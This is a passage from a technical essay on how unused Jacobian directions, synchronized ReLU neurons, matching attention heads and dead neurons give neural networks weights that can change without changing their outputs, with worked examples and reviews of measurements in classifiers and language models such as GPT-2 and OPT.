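Unlike linear dependences among activations, unused directions also depend on the later weights. If the outgoing weight of neuron 1 in the small network rises to 1.1, the unused direction changes from (1, −1, 0) to (1, −1.1, 0). Moving along the old direction then changes the output on (1, 0, 1) by 0.1t. The layer still has an unused direction, but anyone who had moved the weights far along the old one would have to move them again.

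In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar tests how flat such a direction is by moving the weights a distance t along it and measuring how fast the curvature grows. If the output changes as tᵏ, the curvature grows as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, so the slope of a log-log plot gives k. The answer is known for a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have all collapsed to zero. Growing both together gives k = 2 for ReLU and GELU, and k = 3 for squared ReLU. In a transformer block with GELU, the test gave k = 1.95, compared with 1.26 along a single coordinate axis, which was not the flat direction.

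The test would not give a meaningful k for the small network's direction, because the curvature there is exactly zero up to t = 1 and then jumps, so it doesn't follow any power of t.

### How a rank drop travels backward

A layer's Jacobian contains the effects of everything after it. If $p$ are the pre-activations of one layer and $q = W\varphi(p)$ those of the next, the chain rule gives

$$J_p(x) = J_q(x)\, W\, D(x),$$

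where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the activation function at each neuron. For ReLU, the slopes are 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for those that are off.

The rank of a product is at most the smallest rank among its factors, and *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends this rule to compositions of functions. On any single input, the rank of the Jacobian therefore never rises going back through the layers. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a rank drop in the Gram matrix between two later layers always causes one in every earlier layer.

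That is true for one input, but it can fail over a data set because D(x) changes from input to input. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 of the small network feed two later pre-activations, q₁ = a₁ + a₃ and q₂ = a₁ − a₃, and the output is q₁, so q₂ is unused. The Jacobian for (q₁, q₂) is then (1, 0) on every input, and its Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue. But the Jacobian for (p₁, p₃) is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), depending on which neurons are on. Together these span both dimensions, so the earlier layer has no unused direction.

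The argument works if the slopes are the same on all the data, as in a network without nonlinearities. Then, if the later Jacobians span r dimensions, the earlier ones span at most r, and a layer of m neurons has at least m − r unused directions. If the slopes vary, the Jacobians of a ReLU layer with P different on/off patterns can span up to Pr dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons can have a different pattern for nearly every input, so this limit is usually too high to be useful.

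For the same reason, one must measure the Jacobian at the pre-activations. In the smallest GPT-2, the 3,072 hidden activations of a feed-forward layer affect the rest of the model only through 768 outputs. The Gram matrix of the derivatives with respect to these activations therefore has at least 2,304 zero eigenvalues on any data, as does the Gram matrix of the pre-activations themselves. The zero eigenvalues of the derivatives' Gram matrix free none of the layer's first weights, because the derivatives are multiplied by the slopes of GELU, which differ for every token, before they reach those weights.

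Approximate rank drops can build up over several layers. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) analyzes networks of L layers in which a direction fades at a rate t, assuming the direction lines up from layer to layer. The mean square of the derivatives along it shrinks as t²⁽ᴸ⁻ˡ⁾ in layer l. With four layers and t = 0.1, this is of order 0.01 in layer 3, 10⁻⁴ in layer 2 and 10⁻⁶ in layer 1. Trained networks only partly satisfy this assumption, so their derivatives may shrink much less.

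### Skip connections

Transformers and residual image networks add each block's output to its input. If B(x) is the Jacobian of the block's own computation, the chain rule becomes

$$J_{\text{before}}(x) = J_{\text{after}}(x)\,\big(I + B(x)\big).$$

The identity matrix I has full rank, so a low rank in B(x) no longer forces a low rank in the product. If B(x) has rank r and the stream has d dimensions, I + B(x) has rank at least d − r, because I is the sum of I + B(x) and −B(x), and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. In a stream of 768 dimensions, a block whose own Jacobian has rank 100 can remove at most 100 dimensions on any one input. Without the skip connection, it would remove at least 668.

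*Transforming Rank* (2026) describes a tradeoff. When the skip connections dominate, a network preserves rank, but its gradients do less to train the layers to build on one another.

A direction in the residual stream is unused only if every later block and the output are insensitive to it. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the residual stream as part of every layer's input. Otherwise, a direction could look unused because the next block doesn't respond to it, even if a much later block does.

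LayerNorm creates one such direction in models like GPT-2, where every block and the output layer subtract the stream's mean before using it. Adding the same number to every entry of the stream therefore doesn't change the model's output. In the smallest GPT-2, this gives a feed-forward layer's second weight matrix one free direction for each of its 3,072 inputs. The weights can move any distance along these directions without changing the output. The directions come from the architecture, as does the dependence that LayerNorm creates among activations.

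With RMSNorm, if we neglect the small added constant, scaling the whole vector up or down has no effect, so the unused direction is the vector itself, which is different for each token. Suppose the final weight matrix, which turns the normalized stream into logits, has rank d. Then the Jacobian just before the final normalization has rank d − 1 on each token, but rank d over the data if any two tokens have vectors that are not parallel. The last feed-forward layer's second weight matrix therefore gets no exact freedom from this source.

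### Measuring the Jacobian in a large model

The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 logits, and computing the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass for each of them at every token position. Random projections avoid this:

1. Run the model on a text.
2. Multiply each logit by +1 or −1 at random, add them all up, and compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the layer's pre-activations. This takes one backward pass and gives one vector per position.
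3. Repeat for many texts, and average the outer product of each vector with itself.
4. Diagonalize the result, count the eigenvalues below the cutoff and multiply by the number of inputs to the layer.

This works because the product of two different random signs averages to zero and the square of a sign is 1, so the cross terms between different logits cancel on average, leaving K up to a constant factor.

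If KL divergence is the measure of change, one can instead sample a token at each position from the model's own predicted probabilities and take the gradient of its log-probability. The tokens need to come from the model because, as Shirodkar and Narayanan note, the gradients collapse when the correct answers are used as labels and the training loss reaches zero. Every direction would then look unused, whatever the rank of the Jacobian.

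In practice, the projections add noise. Bushnaq and colleagues tried random signs on the outputs while computing the Local Interaction Basis, and found large errors even with as many random vectors as outputs. They therefore computed every output separately and used random signs only for the token positions. They used one random vector per text, because they found it better to use computing time on more texts than on more vectors for the same text. Even so, processing 512,000 tokens with GPT2-small took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. These Jacobians were between neighbouring layers, and each had far fewer outputs than the model has logits.

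Such errors matter less when the aim is only to count exact zeros. Every sampled vector is a combination of rows of the Jacobian, so it has no component along an unused direction. Noise can distort the other eigenvalues, but it can't make a true zero nonzero. Too few samples can still produce false zeros, so the number of sampled vectors must be well above the number of neurons.

After the count, one should move the weights by about 1 along a sample of the directions and measure the behavioral loss. This takes little compute and detects the switching neurons and higher-order terms that K does not capture.

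Shirodkar and Narayanan tested a related count on small models known to have one to four dead directions. They measured how fast the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the gradient Gram matrix shrank as the directions died. On a logarithmic scale, it shrank 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0 times as fast with two, three and four dead directions as with one. This is good evidence that gradient spectra can give the right number, but the test did not measure how many such directions a large model has.

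### Three ranks that are easy to confuse

Papers that report "low-rank Jacobians" or "low-rank gradients" may measure any of several quantities, only one of which gives the number of free weights.

| Quantity | Value in the small network's hidden layer | Does a low value free weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the Jacobian on one input | 0 or 1 | Only if the same direction is unused on every input |
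| Rank of the Jacobians over the data | 2 out of 3 | Yes, to first order |
| Rank of the training gradient | 0, 1 or 2, depending on the targets | No |

The Jacobian's rank on one input can't exceed the number of outputs, so it is low in any wide network with few outputs. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a very low rank in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It uses a modified derivative that reproduces the model's output on one text as a linear map, and a few singular vectors are enough to approximate that map. But the map changes from text to text. If each text uses ten directions and these differ between texts, a few hundred texts can together fill a space of thousands of dimensions.

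Some studies also measure rank with respect to the network's input. *Learning to Compress* (2024) defines a layer's "local rank" as the rank of the derivative of its pre-activations with respect to that input, averaged over the data. This rank measures how many input directions still affect the layer, but doesn't show which of the layer's own directions affect the output. The same limitation applies to a 2022 proof, cited in *Transforming Rank*, that the rank of the input–output Jacobian can only fall with depth, and to the accompanying measurements of the fall in pretrained ResNets, MLP-mixers and vision transformers.

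*Intermediate Outputs Are More Sensitive Than You Think* (2024) estimates a Jacobian's rank as the number of principal components that explain 95% of the variance. Because of this cutoff, the estimate can be low even if every direction is used, like the effective ranks of activations.

The training gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over a batch of inputs. Each term is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activations times the activations. *MSign* (2026) proves that the rank of this sum can't exceed the rank of the derivatives or the rank of the activations. A low-rank Jacobian over the batch therefore implies a low-rank gradient, but the converse isn't true. For example, if the small network's targets are its own outputs, its training gradient is zero even though its Jacobians span two dimensions.

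Training gradients seem to be close to low rank in large language models. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) cites GaLore, a training method that saves memory by projecting each gradient onto a few dimensions while preserving performance. However, gradients at different steps can use different dimensions. Even if the gradient is low-rank at every step, this might be because errors from many inputs cancel in the sum.

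### Image classifiers

The most detailed evidence for classifiers comes from an older paper, Papyan's *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020). Papyan studied the derivatives passed back to each layer in networks that sort images into C classes. He computed them for every image and every possible label, and grouped them by the image's true class and the label. Their weighted Gram matrix had about C large eigenvalues from the averages of the classes, about C² more from the averages of the pairs of true class and label, and a bulk from variation within the pairs.

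Neural collapse would produce an extreme version of this pattern. If all images of a class have the same pre-activations at some layer, they also have the same Jacobian, whose rank is at most C in a network with C outputs. The Jacobians of all C classes together span at most C² dimensions. For 10 classes and a layer of 512 neurons, at least 412 directions would be unused on the training images.

Papyan's bulk shows that the collapse was incomplete. The directions outside the top 110 or so carried less of the derivative, but they still carried some, so the tolerance again determines how many of them count as free. There is less reason to expect a near-complete collapse in layers further from the output.

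The Local Interaction Basis gives a rougher figure for a small classifier. Bushnaq and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. After changing coordinates, they deleted as many connections between neighbouring layers as they could while keeping accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. About 25 connections remained per pair of layers, so accuracy depended on at most about 25 of the 60 directions in each hidden layer.

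That leaves at least 35 directions per layer that hardly affect accuracy. This count probably overstates the number of free directions because, as with SliceGPT, unchanged accuracy doesn't mean unchanged outputs. The networks were also only about 47% accurate, so they may have used fewer directions than a good classifier would. The change of coordinates removes directions with low variance in the activations as well as those with small derivatives, so the Jacobian may not account for all 35.

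### Transformers and language models

Bushnaq and colleagues also examined five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Some of the free directions in these models come from the architecture, and we can count them. The residual stream has 128 dimensions and the model has 113 outputs, so at least 15 directions in the final stream have no effect on the output, whatever the data. The model has no normalization and its final map is linear, so the second weight matrix of the feed-forward layer, with 512 inputs, has at least 15 × 512 = 7,680 directions that are free at any distance.

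The researchers looked for further unused directions in the stream between the attention layer and the feed-forward layer. They examined the first 25 principal components in each of the five models, 125 in total, and found about 14 that varied with the input but had no visible effect on later layers. If these are truly unused, each frees 128 weights in the attention layer's output matrix. The researchers identified them by eye from plots and expected some false positives. They didn't examine the lower-variance components, more of which may be unused.

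Language models usually have many more outputs than dimensions in the residual stream, so their architecture doesn't guarantee unused directions in the same way. The final weight matrix, called the LM head, has one row for each token and one column for each residual stream dimension. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes it as a bottleneck for gradients. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, 95 to 99% of the norm of the gradient with respect to the logits lay in directions that the LM head can't pass back.

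This loss happens among the V logits, where the head can pass back at most D dimensions. It doesn't mean that 95% of the model's internal directions are unused. If the head has rank D, a change in any of the D dimensions of its input still changes the logits. Godey and Artzi also found that the rank of the logit gradient grows with the batch size and approaches V. This is the rank of the training errors in logit space, and it can be far above D without affecting the Jacobian of a hidden layer.

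A related experiment suggests that many of the D dimensions may matter little for average performance. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) trained new LM heads of limited rank on the fixed final activations of several models. Performance began to drop noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a retrained head could therefore leave about 3,000 unused with little loss in performance. But these heads were built to have low rank, so the result doesn't show that the original heads also leave dimensions unused.

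Training a whole model with such a head hurts performance more. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters each, with head ranks from 32 to 4,096. The loss kept improving as the rank increased, all the way to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with only about a sixteenth of the data.

This comparison mixes two effects, because a low-rank head limits both what the model can output and which gradients it receives. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated them by reducing the rank of the gradient sent into the transformer while leaving the logits and the head's own updates unchanged. At half rank, the loss of the larger of two models rose by 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.100), so the deleted half of the gradient was useful during training. The experiment did not establish that an ordinary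 LM head harms training.

For hidden layers, recent measurements mostly concern training gradients. *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (2026) computed expected Gram matrices of the gradients for the attention weights of three models with random weights and about 1 billion parameters. All had a clear diagonal component, which suggests that the gradients were spread over many dimensions. Because the weights were random, the result is only a baseline for what training might change. An average over many random networks can also have full rank even when no single network's matrix does.

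*Spectral Lens* (2026) studied language models during training. It computed one loss gradient per validation text and compared the spectra for different weight matrices in the same layer. The spectra differed between matrices, so a figure for one matrix can't represent the whole layer or the whole model.

The choice of optimizer may matter too. Shirodkar found that a standard optimizer could leave a deep network's dead directions too diffuse to measure, while one that orthogonalizes its updates produced clean ones. If this also holds in large models, two language models with the same architecture and training text could have very different numbers of dead directions.

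## How neurons that switch together free weights, and how often they do

Two ReLU neurons in the same layer are synchronized if they are on for exactly the same inputs in the data, like neurons 1 and 2 of the small network. For each input, either both neurons pass on their pre-activations or neither does. They can therefore carry different mixtures of the two pre-activations, as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing.

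### Mixing a block and undoing it

If neuron A is synchronized with B, and B with C, then A is also synchronized with C. Every layer therefore splits into synchronized blocks, each containing all the neurons that share a particular on-off pattern. A neuron with a unique pattern forms a block by itself.

Take a block of k neurons. Let $W_S$ be the matrix of their incoming weights, with one row per neuron, and $V_S$ the matrix of their outgoing weights, with one column per neuron. Let r(x) be 1 if the block is on for input x and 0 if it is off. The block then adds

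$$V_S\, r(x)\, W_S\, a(x)$$

to the pre-activations of the next layer. Since r(x) is a single number for the whole block, it can move past any matrix. For every invertible k × k matrix C,

$$\big(V_S C^{-1}\big)\, r(x)\, \big(C W_S\big)\, a(x) = V_S\, r(x)\, W_S\, a(x).$$

The weights $CW_S$ and $V_SC^{-1}$ therefore give the same outputs as the original weights, provided that the mixed neurons keep the original switching pattern. If the neurons switched in different patterns, $r(x)$ would be a diagonal matrix with unequal entries. Such a matrix doesn't generally commute with $C$, so $C$ and $C^{-1}$ wouldn't cancel.

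C has k² entries, and if the block's pre-activations are linearly independent, each entry gives a free direction. The k diagonal entries rescale single neurons, which any ReLU network allows. The other k² − k entries mix one neuron into another, and they are free only because the neurons switch together. A pair has two of these entries, and a block of ten has 90. The argument also works for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant, with r(x) equal to that constant when the block is off.

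Bushnaq and colleagues, who derived this source of freedom, preserve the pattern by allowing only matrices C with no negative entries. On any input, all the pre-activations in a block have the same sign, so adding positive multiples of them can't change that sign.

### The pair in the small network

Add t times the incoming weights of neuron 2 to those of neuron 1, and change neuron 2's outgoing weight from 1 to 1 − t. When both neurons are on, they contribute

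$$(p_1 + t\,p_2) + (1-t)\,p_2 = p_1 + p_2,$$

the same as before. Neuron 1 keeps its pattern as long as p₁ + tp₂ has the same sign as p₁. On the four inputs where the pair is on, (p₁, p₂) is (2, 1), (1, 2), (5, 4) or (4, 5), and the other four inputs have the same values with a minus sign. The tightest condition comes from (1, 2), which requires 1 + 2t > 0. The outputs therefore stay the same for every t above −1/2.

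| t | Neuron 1's pre-activation on (0, 1, 1) | Neuron 2's outgoing weight | Behavioral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 21 | −9 | 0 |

At t = 1, neuron 2 has no effect on the output, so the network uses only two of its three hidden neurons. At t = −1, neuron 1 switches at the wrong time on four inputs, and the output is too high by 1 on each of them.

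The mixing matrix here has t as an off-diagonal entry, so Bushnaq and colleagues' condition would allow only t ≥ 0. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because small negative values of t also work. In general, t can go as low as minus the smallest ratio p₁/p₂ in the data. A large data set will probably contain an input for which this ratio is tiny, and then nearly all the allowed values of t are positive. Such a one-sided direction still counts in full toward the effective parameter count, because halving a volume at every tolerance doesn't change how fast it shrinks with the tolerance.

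The sign condition does matter for a method in the same paper. To make the interactions in a network sparser, Bushnaq and colleagues take C to be the inverse of a square part of the weight matrix, so that each neuron in a block reads a different input. An inverse usually has negative entries. In the small network it is

$$C = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives the two neurons the pre-activations x₁ and x₂ and the outgoing weights 3 and 3. All eight outputs stay the same. But suppose the data also included (3, −1, 2). Neurons 1 and 2 would still be synchronized, with pre-activations of 5 and 1, and would contribute 6 to the output. After the change, one neuron has a pre-activation of 3 and the other of −1, so they contribute 9. The method can therefore fail even for exactly synchronized neurons, and its user should check the outputs on the data.

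### When the pre-activations are dependent

If a block's pre-activations are linearly dependent, some of the k² entries only repeat freedom that another source provides. For this general case, Bushnaq and colleagues give the number of additional directions as s², where s is the number of dimensions that the block's pre-activations span over the data. A layer with several blocks contributes the sum

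$$\sum_{\text{blocks}} s^2.$$

In the small network, neurons 1 and 2 have s = 2 and together contribute four directions, and neuron 3 has s = 1 and contributes one. Three of these five directions are ordinary scaling, and some overlap with the other sources.

The formula needs two corrections. First, s should be computed only from inputs on which the block is on, because its activations are zero on all the others. If a block of 50 neurons is on for only three inputs, s is at most 3, however much the block's pre-activations vary on other inputs.

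The other correction applies when s is less than k. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, so that s = 1 and the formula gives one direction. Each neuron can still be rescaled separately, and neither rescaling is among the directions that come from the dependence between their activations, because those directions change only outgoing weights. If the two neurons' outgoing weights are linearly independent, the correct number is therefore 2. For a block of k neurons with linearly independent outgoing weights, the correct number is ks, which equals s² only when the pre-activations are also linearly independent.

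*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), an older theoretical paper, studies shared patterns in networks with one hidden layer, one output and a single number x as input. Each neuron has pre-activation wx + b and switches at the breakpoint x = −b/w. Two neurons have the same pattern if they switch on in the same direction and no data point lies between their breakpoints. The paper proves that sharing a pattern makes gradients dependent and gives the Hessian zero eigenvalues. With many more neurons than data points, some neurons must share a pattern, because there are too few gaps between the points for every neuron to have its own.

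However, every pre-activation in such a network is a combination of x and a constant, so s is at most 2 in any block. A block of 50 neurons that is on for two or more data points has 150 weights and biases. The outputs fix only two combinations of them, the slope and height of the line the block adds, so 148 directions are free. Linearly dependent activations account for 48 of these, among the outgoing weights, and unused directions among the pre-activations account for 98, among the incoming weights and biases. Synchronization adds only the remaining two.

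For H neurons and N data points, under certain conditions, the paper proves that the share of zero eigenvalues is at least

$$1 - \frac{2N-3}{3H+1}.$$

With 1,000 neurons and 100 points, the bound is 93.4%. But the Hessian of a one-output network on 100 inputs has rank at most 100, so at least 96.7% of its eigenvalues are zero regardless of which neurons switch together. The bound is weaker than this limit from sample size, so it gives no evidence about synchronization.

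In the paper's training experiments, when the initial weights were scaled so that breakpoints moved easily, the breakpoints gathered in tight clusters at some of the data points, and whole clusters sometimes moved together. Neurons whose breakpoints lie close together have nearly the same pattern, so training can push neurons toward synchronization, at least in very small networks.

### A layer that switches as one

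Suppose all the neurons of a layer form one block, and that this layer and its neighbours all have width d. The two weight matrices around the layer have 2d² weights in total. If the incoming matrix has full rank, C contributes d² free directions, which leaves d² effective parameters, as many as the weights in a single matrix connecting the neighbouring layers directly. For d = 1,000, the two matrices have two million weights but only one million effective parameters.

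A layer with no nonlinearity gives the same count, because its neurons are effectively always on. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that linear steps add no effective parameters, since they pass variables on without computing anything new from them. A layer with more distinct on-off patterns gets fewer free directions from this source.

### Neurons that are always on or always off

ReLU neurons that are on for every input in the data form their own block, which is linear on the data. In a network with biases, each of these neurons adds one more free direction. Raising the neuron's bias by a small amount c raises its activation by c on every input, and lowering each bias in the next layer by c times the corresponding outgoing weight cancels the effect on the next layer. A block of k always-on neurons with independent pre-activations therefore has k² + k free directions.

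Neurons that are off for every input are called dead. They also share a pattern, but mixing them adds no free directions because all their weights are already free. A dead neuron with d incoming weights, including its bias, and m outgoing weights has d + m free directions. The outgoing weights can take any values as long as the neuron stays off, because they multiply zero. The incoming weights can move until some input switches the neuron on. These directions are already counted under the other two sources, because a dead neuron has a constant activation of zero and an unused pre-activation.

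In the small network, no neuron is dead or always on. If the data consisted only of (−1, 0, −1) and (−2, −1, −3), all three neurons would be dead and all 12 weights would be free.

A neuron that is always on or always off for the data may still switch for other inputs. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) looked for neurons they call stable, whose state is the same for every input in a given range. For MNIST, the range was every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, including images that look nothing like digits. To prove that a neuron is stable, they computed the maximum and minimum of its pre-activation using mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method that handles on-off variables exactly.

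Their algorithm deletes neurons that are always off. It also deletes an always-on neuron if its incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other always-on neurons, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. If a whole layer is always on, the algorithm replaces it with a direct connection. The count for a fully synchronized layer also suggests that this replacement is possible.

They tested it on classifiers with two hidden layers, some trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. Each row of the table is an average over 31 networks.

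| Neurons per layer | Strength of the ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Removed from layer 1 | Removed from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 96.68% | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

A weak penalty made neurons removable and slightly raised accuracy, so removable neurons aren't necessarily a sign of failed training. The unpenalized networks may still have freedom on the digits despite the zeros in the table. A neuron may stay in the same state on all real digits but change state on some image of random noise. The algorithm also keeps always-on neurons whose incoming weights are independent, although k such neurons have k² + k free directions.

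Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, sped up the search and applied it to networks with up to 800 neurons per layer. With an ℓ1 penalty that did not reduce accuracy, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from MNIST classifiers, and up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Their method begins by running the training images through the network and ruling out every neuron that is on for some images and off for others. This takes a few seconds and is the only step needed to count free directions on those images. The slow part is proving that each remaining neuron stays in the same state for every other image. Neurons that pass the fast check but fail the proof are constant because of the data, so comparing the two counts would separate data-dependent freedom from freedom that holds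 on the whole range.

### Finding blocks and near-matches

To count the free directions from synchronized neurons in a layer, one can proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the data and record a 1 for each neuron and input if the neuron is on, and a 0 if it is off.
2. Set aside the neurons that are never on.
3. Group the remaining neurons by identical records. These groups are the synchronized blocks.
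4. For each block, compute the Gram matrix of its activations, count the eigenvalues above the cutoff to get s, and multiply s by the number of neurons in the block. If their outgoing weights are linearly dependent, the Jacobian count already includes some of these directions.
5. Score the pairs of neurons whose records don't quite match.

The score should measure how much error it causes to treat two neurons as synchronized when they aren't. Add t times neuron j's incoming weights to neuron i's, and lower j's outgoing weight by t times i's outgoing weight v. For small t, the two changes cancel on every input where the neurons are both on or both off. On an input where only one of them is on, one change takes effect without the other, and the output moves by $t\,v\,p_j(x)$, up to sign, if it is linear in the activations. The behavioral loss is therefore t²v²E, where

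$$E_{ij} = \frac1n\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \big(r_i(x)-r_j(x)\big)^2\, p_j(x)^2 .$$

This is zero for synchronized neurons, and it is small if neuron j is close to its switching point whenever only one of the two is on. With v = 1, the loss at t = 1 is about E, so we can treat the mixing as free when E is below the tolerance ε.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a score of this kind, but their printed formula seems to contain a slip. It compares the two neurons' pre-activations whenever one of them is on, so it gives 1 instead of the corrected score of 0 for neurons 1 and 2 of the small network, which are exactly synchronized.

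The score depends on which neuron is mixed into which. Neurons 1 and 3 of the small network disagree on four of the eight inputs. On those inputs, p₃ is always 1 or −1, and p₁ is as large as 4. Mixing neuron 3 into neuron 1 gives a score of 0.5, and the reverse gives 4.25, so at a tolerance of 1 only the first would count as free.

Computing the score for every pair in a layer takes only two matrix products, one between the on-off records and the squared pre-activations, and one between the on-off records and the squared activations. The share of inputs on which two neurons are in the same state is easier to compute but misleading for neurons that are rarely on. Two independent neurons that are each on for 1% of inputs are in the same state on 98% of them, almost always because both are off.

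Near-matches also don't form blocks as neatly as exact matches do, because neuron A may nearly match B, and B nearly match C, while A and C differ a lot. *Mixture-of-Rookies* (2022) describes the same problem in a method for saving computation. Linking each neuron to its closest neighbour would create long chains, so the method builds each cluster around one central neuron. One could group near-matches the same way, requiring every member to have a low score with the central neuron.

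A small sample makes neurons look more synchronized than they are. If two neurons are each on for one token in a million, a sample of a few thousand tokens may contain only one input that activates either. Adding data can split a block but never join two, so the number of exact matches never rises. As with the rank of the Hessian, one should keep adding inputs until the count stops changing.

### Attention heads with matching patterns

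An attention head's pattern, the weights it gives to the tokens, plays the same role as r(x), because the head's output is linear in its values once the pattern is fixed. If two heads in one layer have the same attention pattern on every input in the data, we can mix their value vectors and change their output matrices to undo the mixing.

Only the product of a head's value and output matrices matters, so the architecture alone gives each head $d_{\text{head}}^2$ free directions, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in its value vectors. Two matching heads behave like one head with twice as many dimensions, which has $4d_{\text{head}}^2$ free directions. If their value matrices have full rank, the match therefore adds $2d_{\text{head}}^2$ directions to the $2d_{\text{head}}^2$ that the two heads have separately. With 64 dimensions per head, as in the smallest GPT-2, each matching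 pair adds 8,192 directions.

The freedom is greater than for ReLU neurons. A head's attention pattern depends only on its queries and keys, so mixing the values doesn't change it. C can be any invertible matrix, including one with negative entries, and the weights can move any distance.

In many recent models, several heads share one value matrix. If two heads that share it also have the same attention pattern, their outputs are identical. The activations that enter the output matrix are then linearly dependent, and the count for linear dependence includes this case.

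For heads that nearly match, one can again measure the error by applying head 1's pattern to head 2's values, subtracting head 2's actual result, multiplying the difference by the output matrix, and averaging its squared length. Comparing attention patterns averaged over many texts is only a proxy, because two heads can have the same average pattern and still attend to different tokens in every text. Conversely, two patterns that differ only on tokens with nearly identical values are interchangeable in practice.

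### Dead neurons in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues credit one researcher with experiments on neuron synchronization, but their paper includes no results from them in the main text or in its only appendix, which covers linear networks. Most available measurements are of dead neurons, which are easier to find.

The most detailed count is for OPT, Meta's family of language models with ReLU feed-forward layers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of text and code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were never on. All the incoming and outgoing weights of such a neuron are free, so over 70% of the feed-forward weights in those layers are free on this data.

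The dead neurons were all in the first half of each network, so these shares don't represent the whole model. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons were active less often. Voita and colleagues point out that some of the dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to occur in their sample, so deleting them could change the model's behaviour on other text.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports results for models trained with an ℓ1 penalty to make their activations sparse. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of feed-forward neurons went unused during a whole training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties left more unused. This figure isn't directly comparable with the OPT one, which comes from a sample of 20 million tokens and so gives each neuron many more chances to switch on. The paper also reports preliminary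 evidence that reviving dead neurons could improve performance. If so, at least some of them are wasted capacity rather than detectors for rare patterns.

How long a neuron must be off before its weights count as free depends on the purpose. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that a neuron that is off for all 8,192 tokens in a batch can switch on again later. It receives no gradient while off, so it can return only if something else, such as a change in an earlier layer, raises its pre-activation. The paper argues that the model stops taking up unused neurons after some point early in training, and suggests removing them for the last 90% of training. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse, so the unused ones are not interchangeable with the rest.

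### Signs of synchronization among living neurons

Voita and colleagues also found token detectors, which are neurons that are on almost exactly when the current token is one of a few variants of a word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Two detectors for the same tokens in the same layer would be nearly synchronized, but the definition allows 5% exceptions in each direction, so they may still differ on many inputs. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, only about 0.2% of its feed-forward neurons.

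Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover the positions, and Voita and colleagues report that none is redundant. These neurons, at least, respond in different patterns instead of repeating the same one.

A footnote in the same paper gives a more promising example: for many neurons, most activations occur on the token that marks the beginning of a text. Nothing comes before this token, so the model computes the same activations for it every time. Any neurons that are on only for this token form a block with s = 1. Much of that block's freedom would come from linear dependence, since k activations that always take the same k values when on have k − 1 independent linear dependences. The footnote doesn't give the number of neurons that are on only for this token.

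*ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) measured the share of neurons in ReLU language models that remain unused as the models process more tokens. If every token used a random 3% of the neurons, only about 5% would still be unused after 100 tokens. The measured shares were higher than in a random baseline of this kind, so the models use the same neurons repeatedly.

This is a weak proxy for synchronization. Suppose half the neurons in a layer are dead and the other half switch on independently. The layer will reuse neurons far more than chance predicts because half of them are never used, even if no two live neurons are synchronized. Differences in how often neurons are on have the same effect.

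*Mixture-of-Rookies* comes closer to comparing individual neurons. It groups neurons whose incoming weights point in similar directions, and uses one neuron's output to help predict which others in its group will be off. Adding this to another predictor saved more computation with a small loss in accuracy, so neurons with similar weights tend to switch together. But the method tolerates some wrong predictions, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs of neurons switch together on every input.

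The angle between two neurons' weights is only a proxy for how often they switch together. If the neurons have no biases and inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of inputs that turn on exactly one of the two is the angle divided by 180°. The weights of neurons 1 and 2 in the small network are 37° apart, so exactly one of them would be on for about a fifth of such inputs. In the data, they are both on or both off for each of the eight inputs, because none of those inputs lies between their switching boundaries.

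Any of these studies could have measured this directly, because the counting procedure needs the same on-off records they used. Grouping the neurons with identical records in each layer of one OPT model would give the number and sizes of its exact blocks on a given set of texts. The pre-activations from the same run would give the scores for near-matches.

### Smooth and gated activation functions

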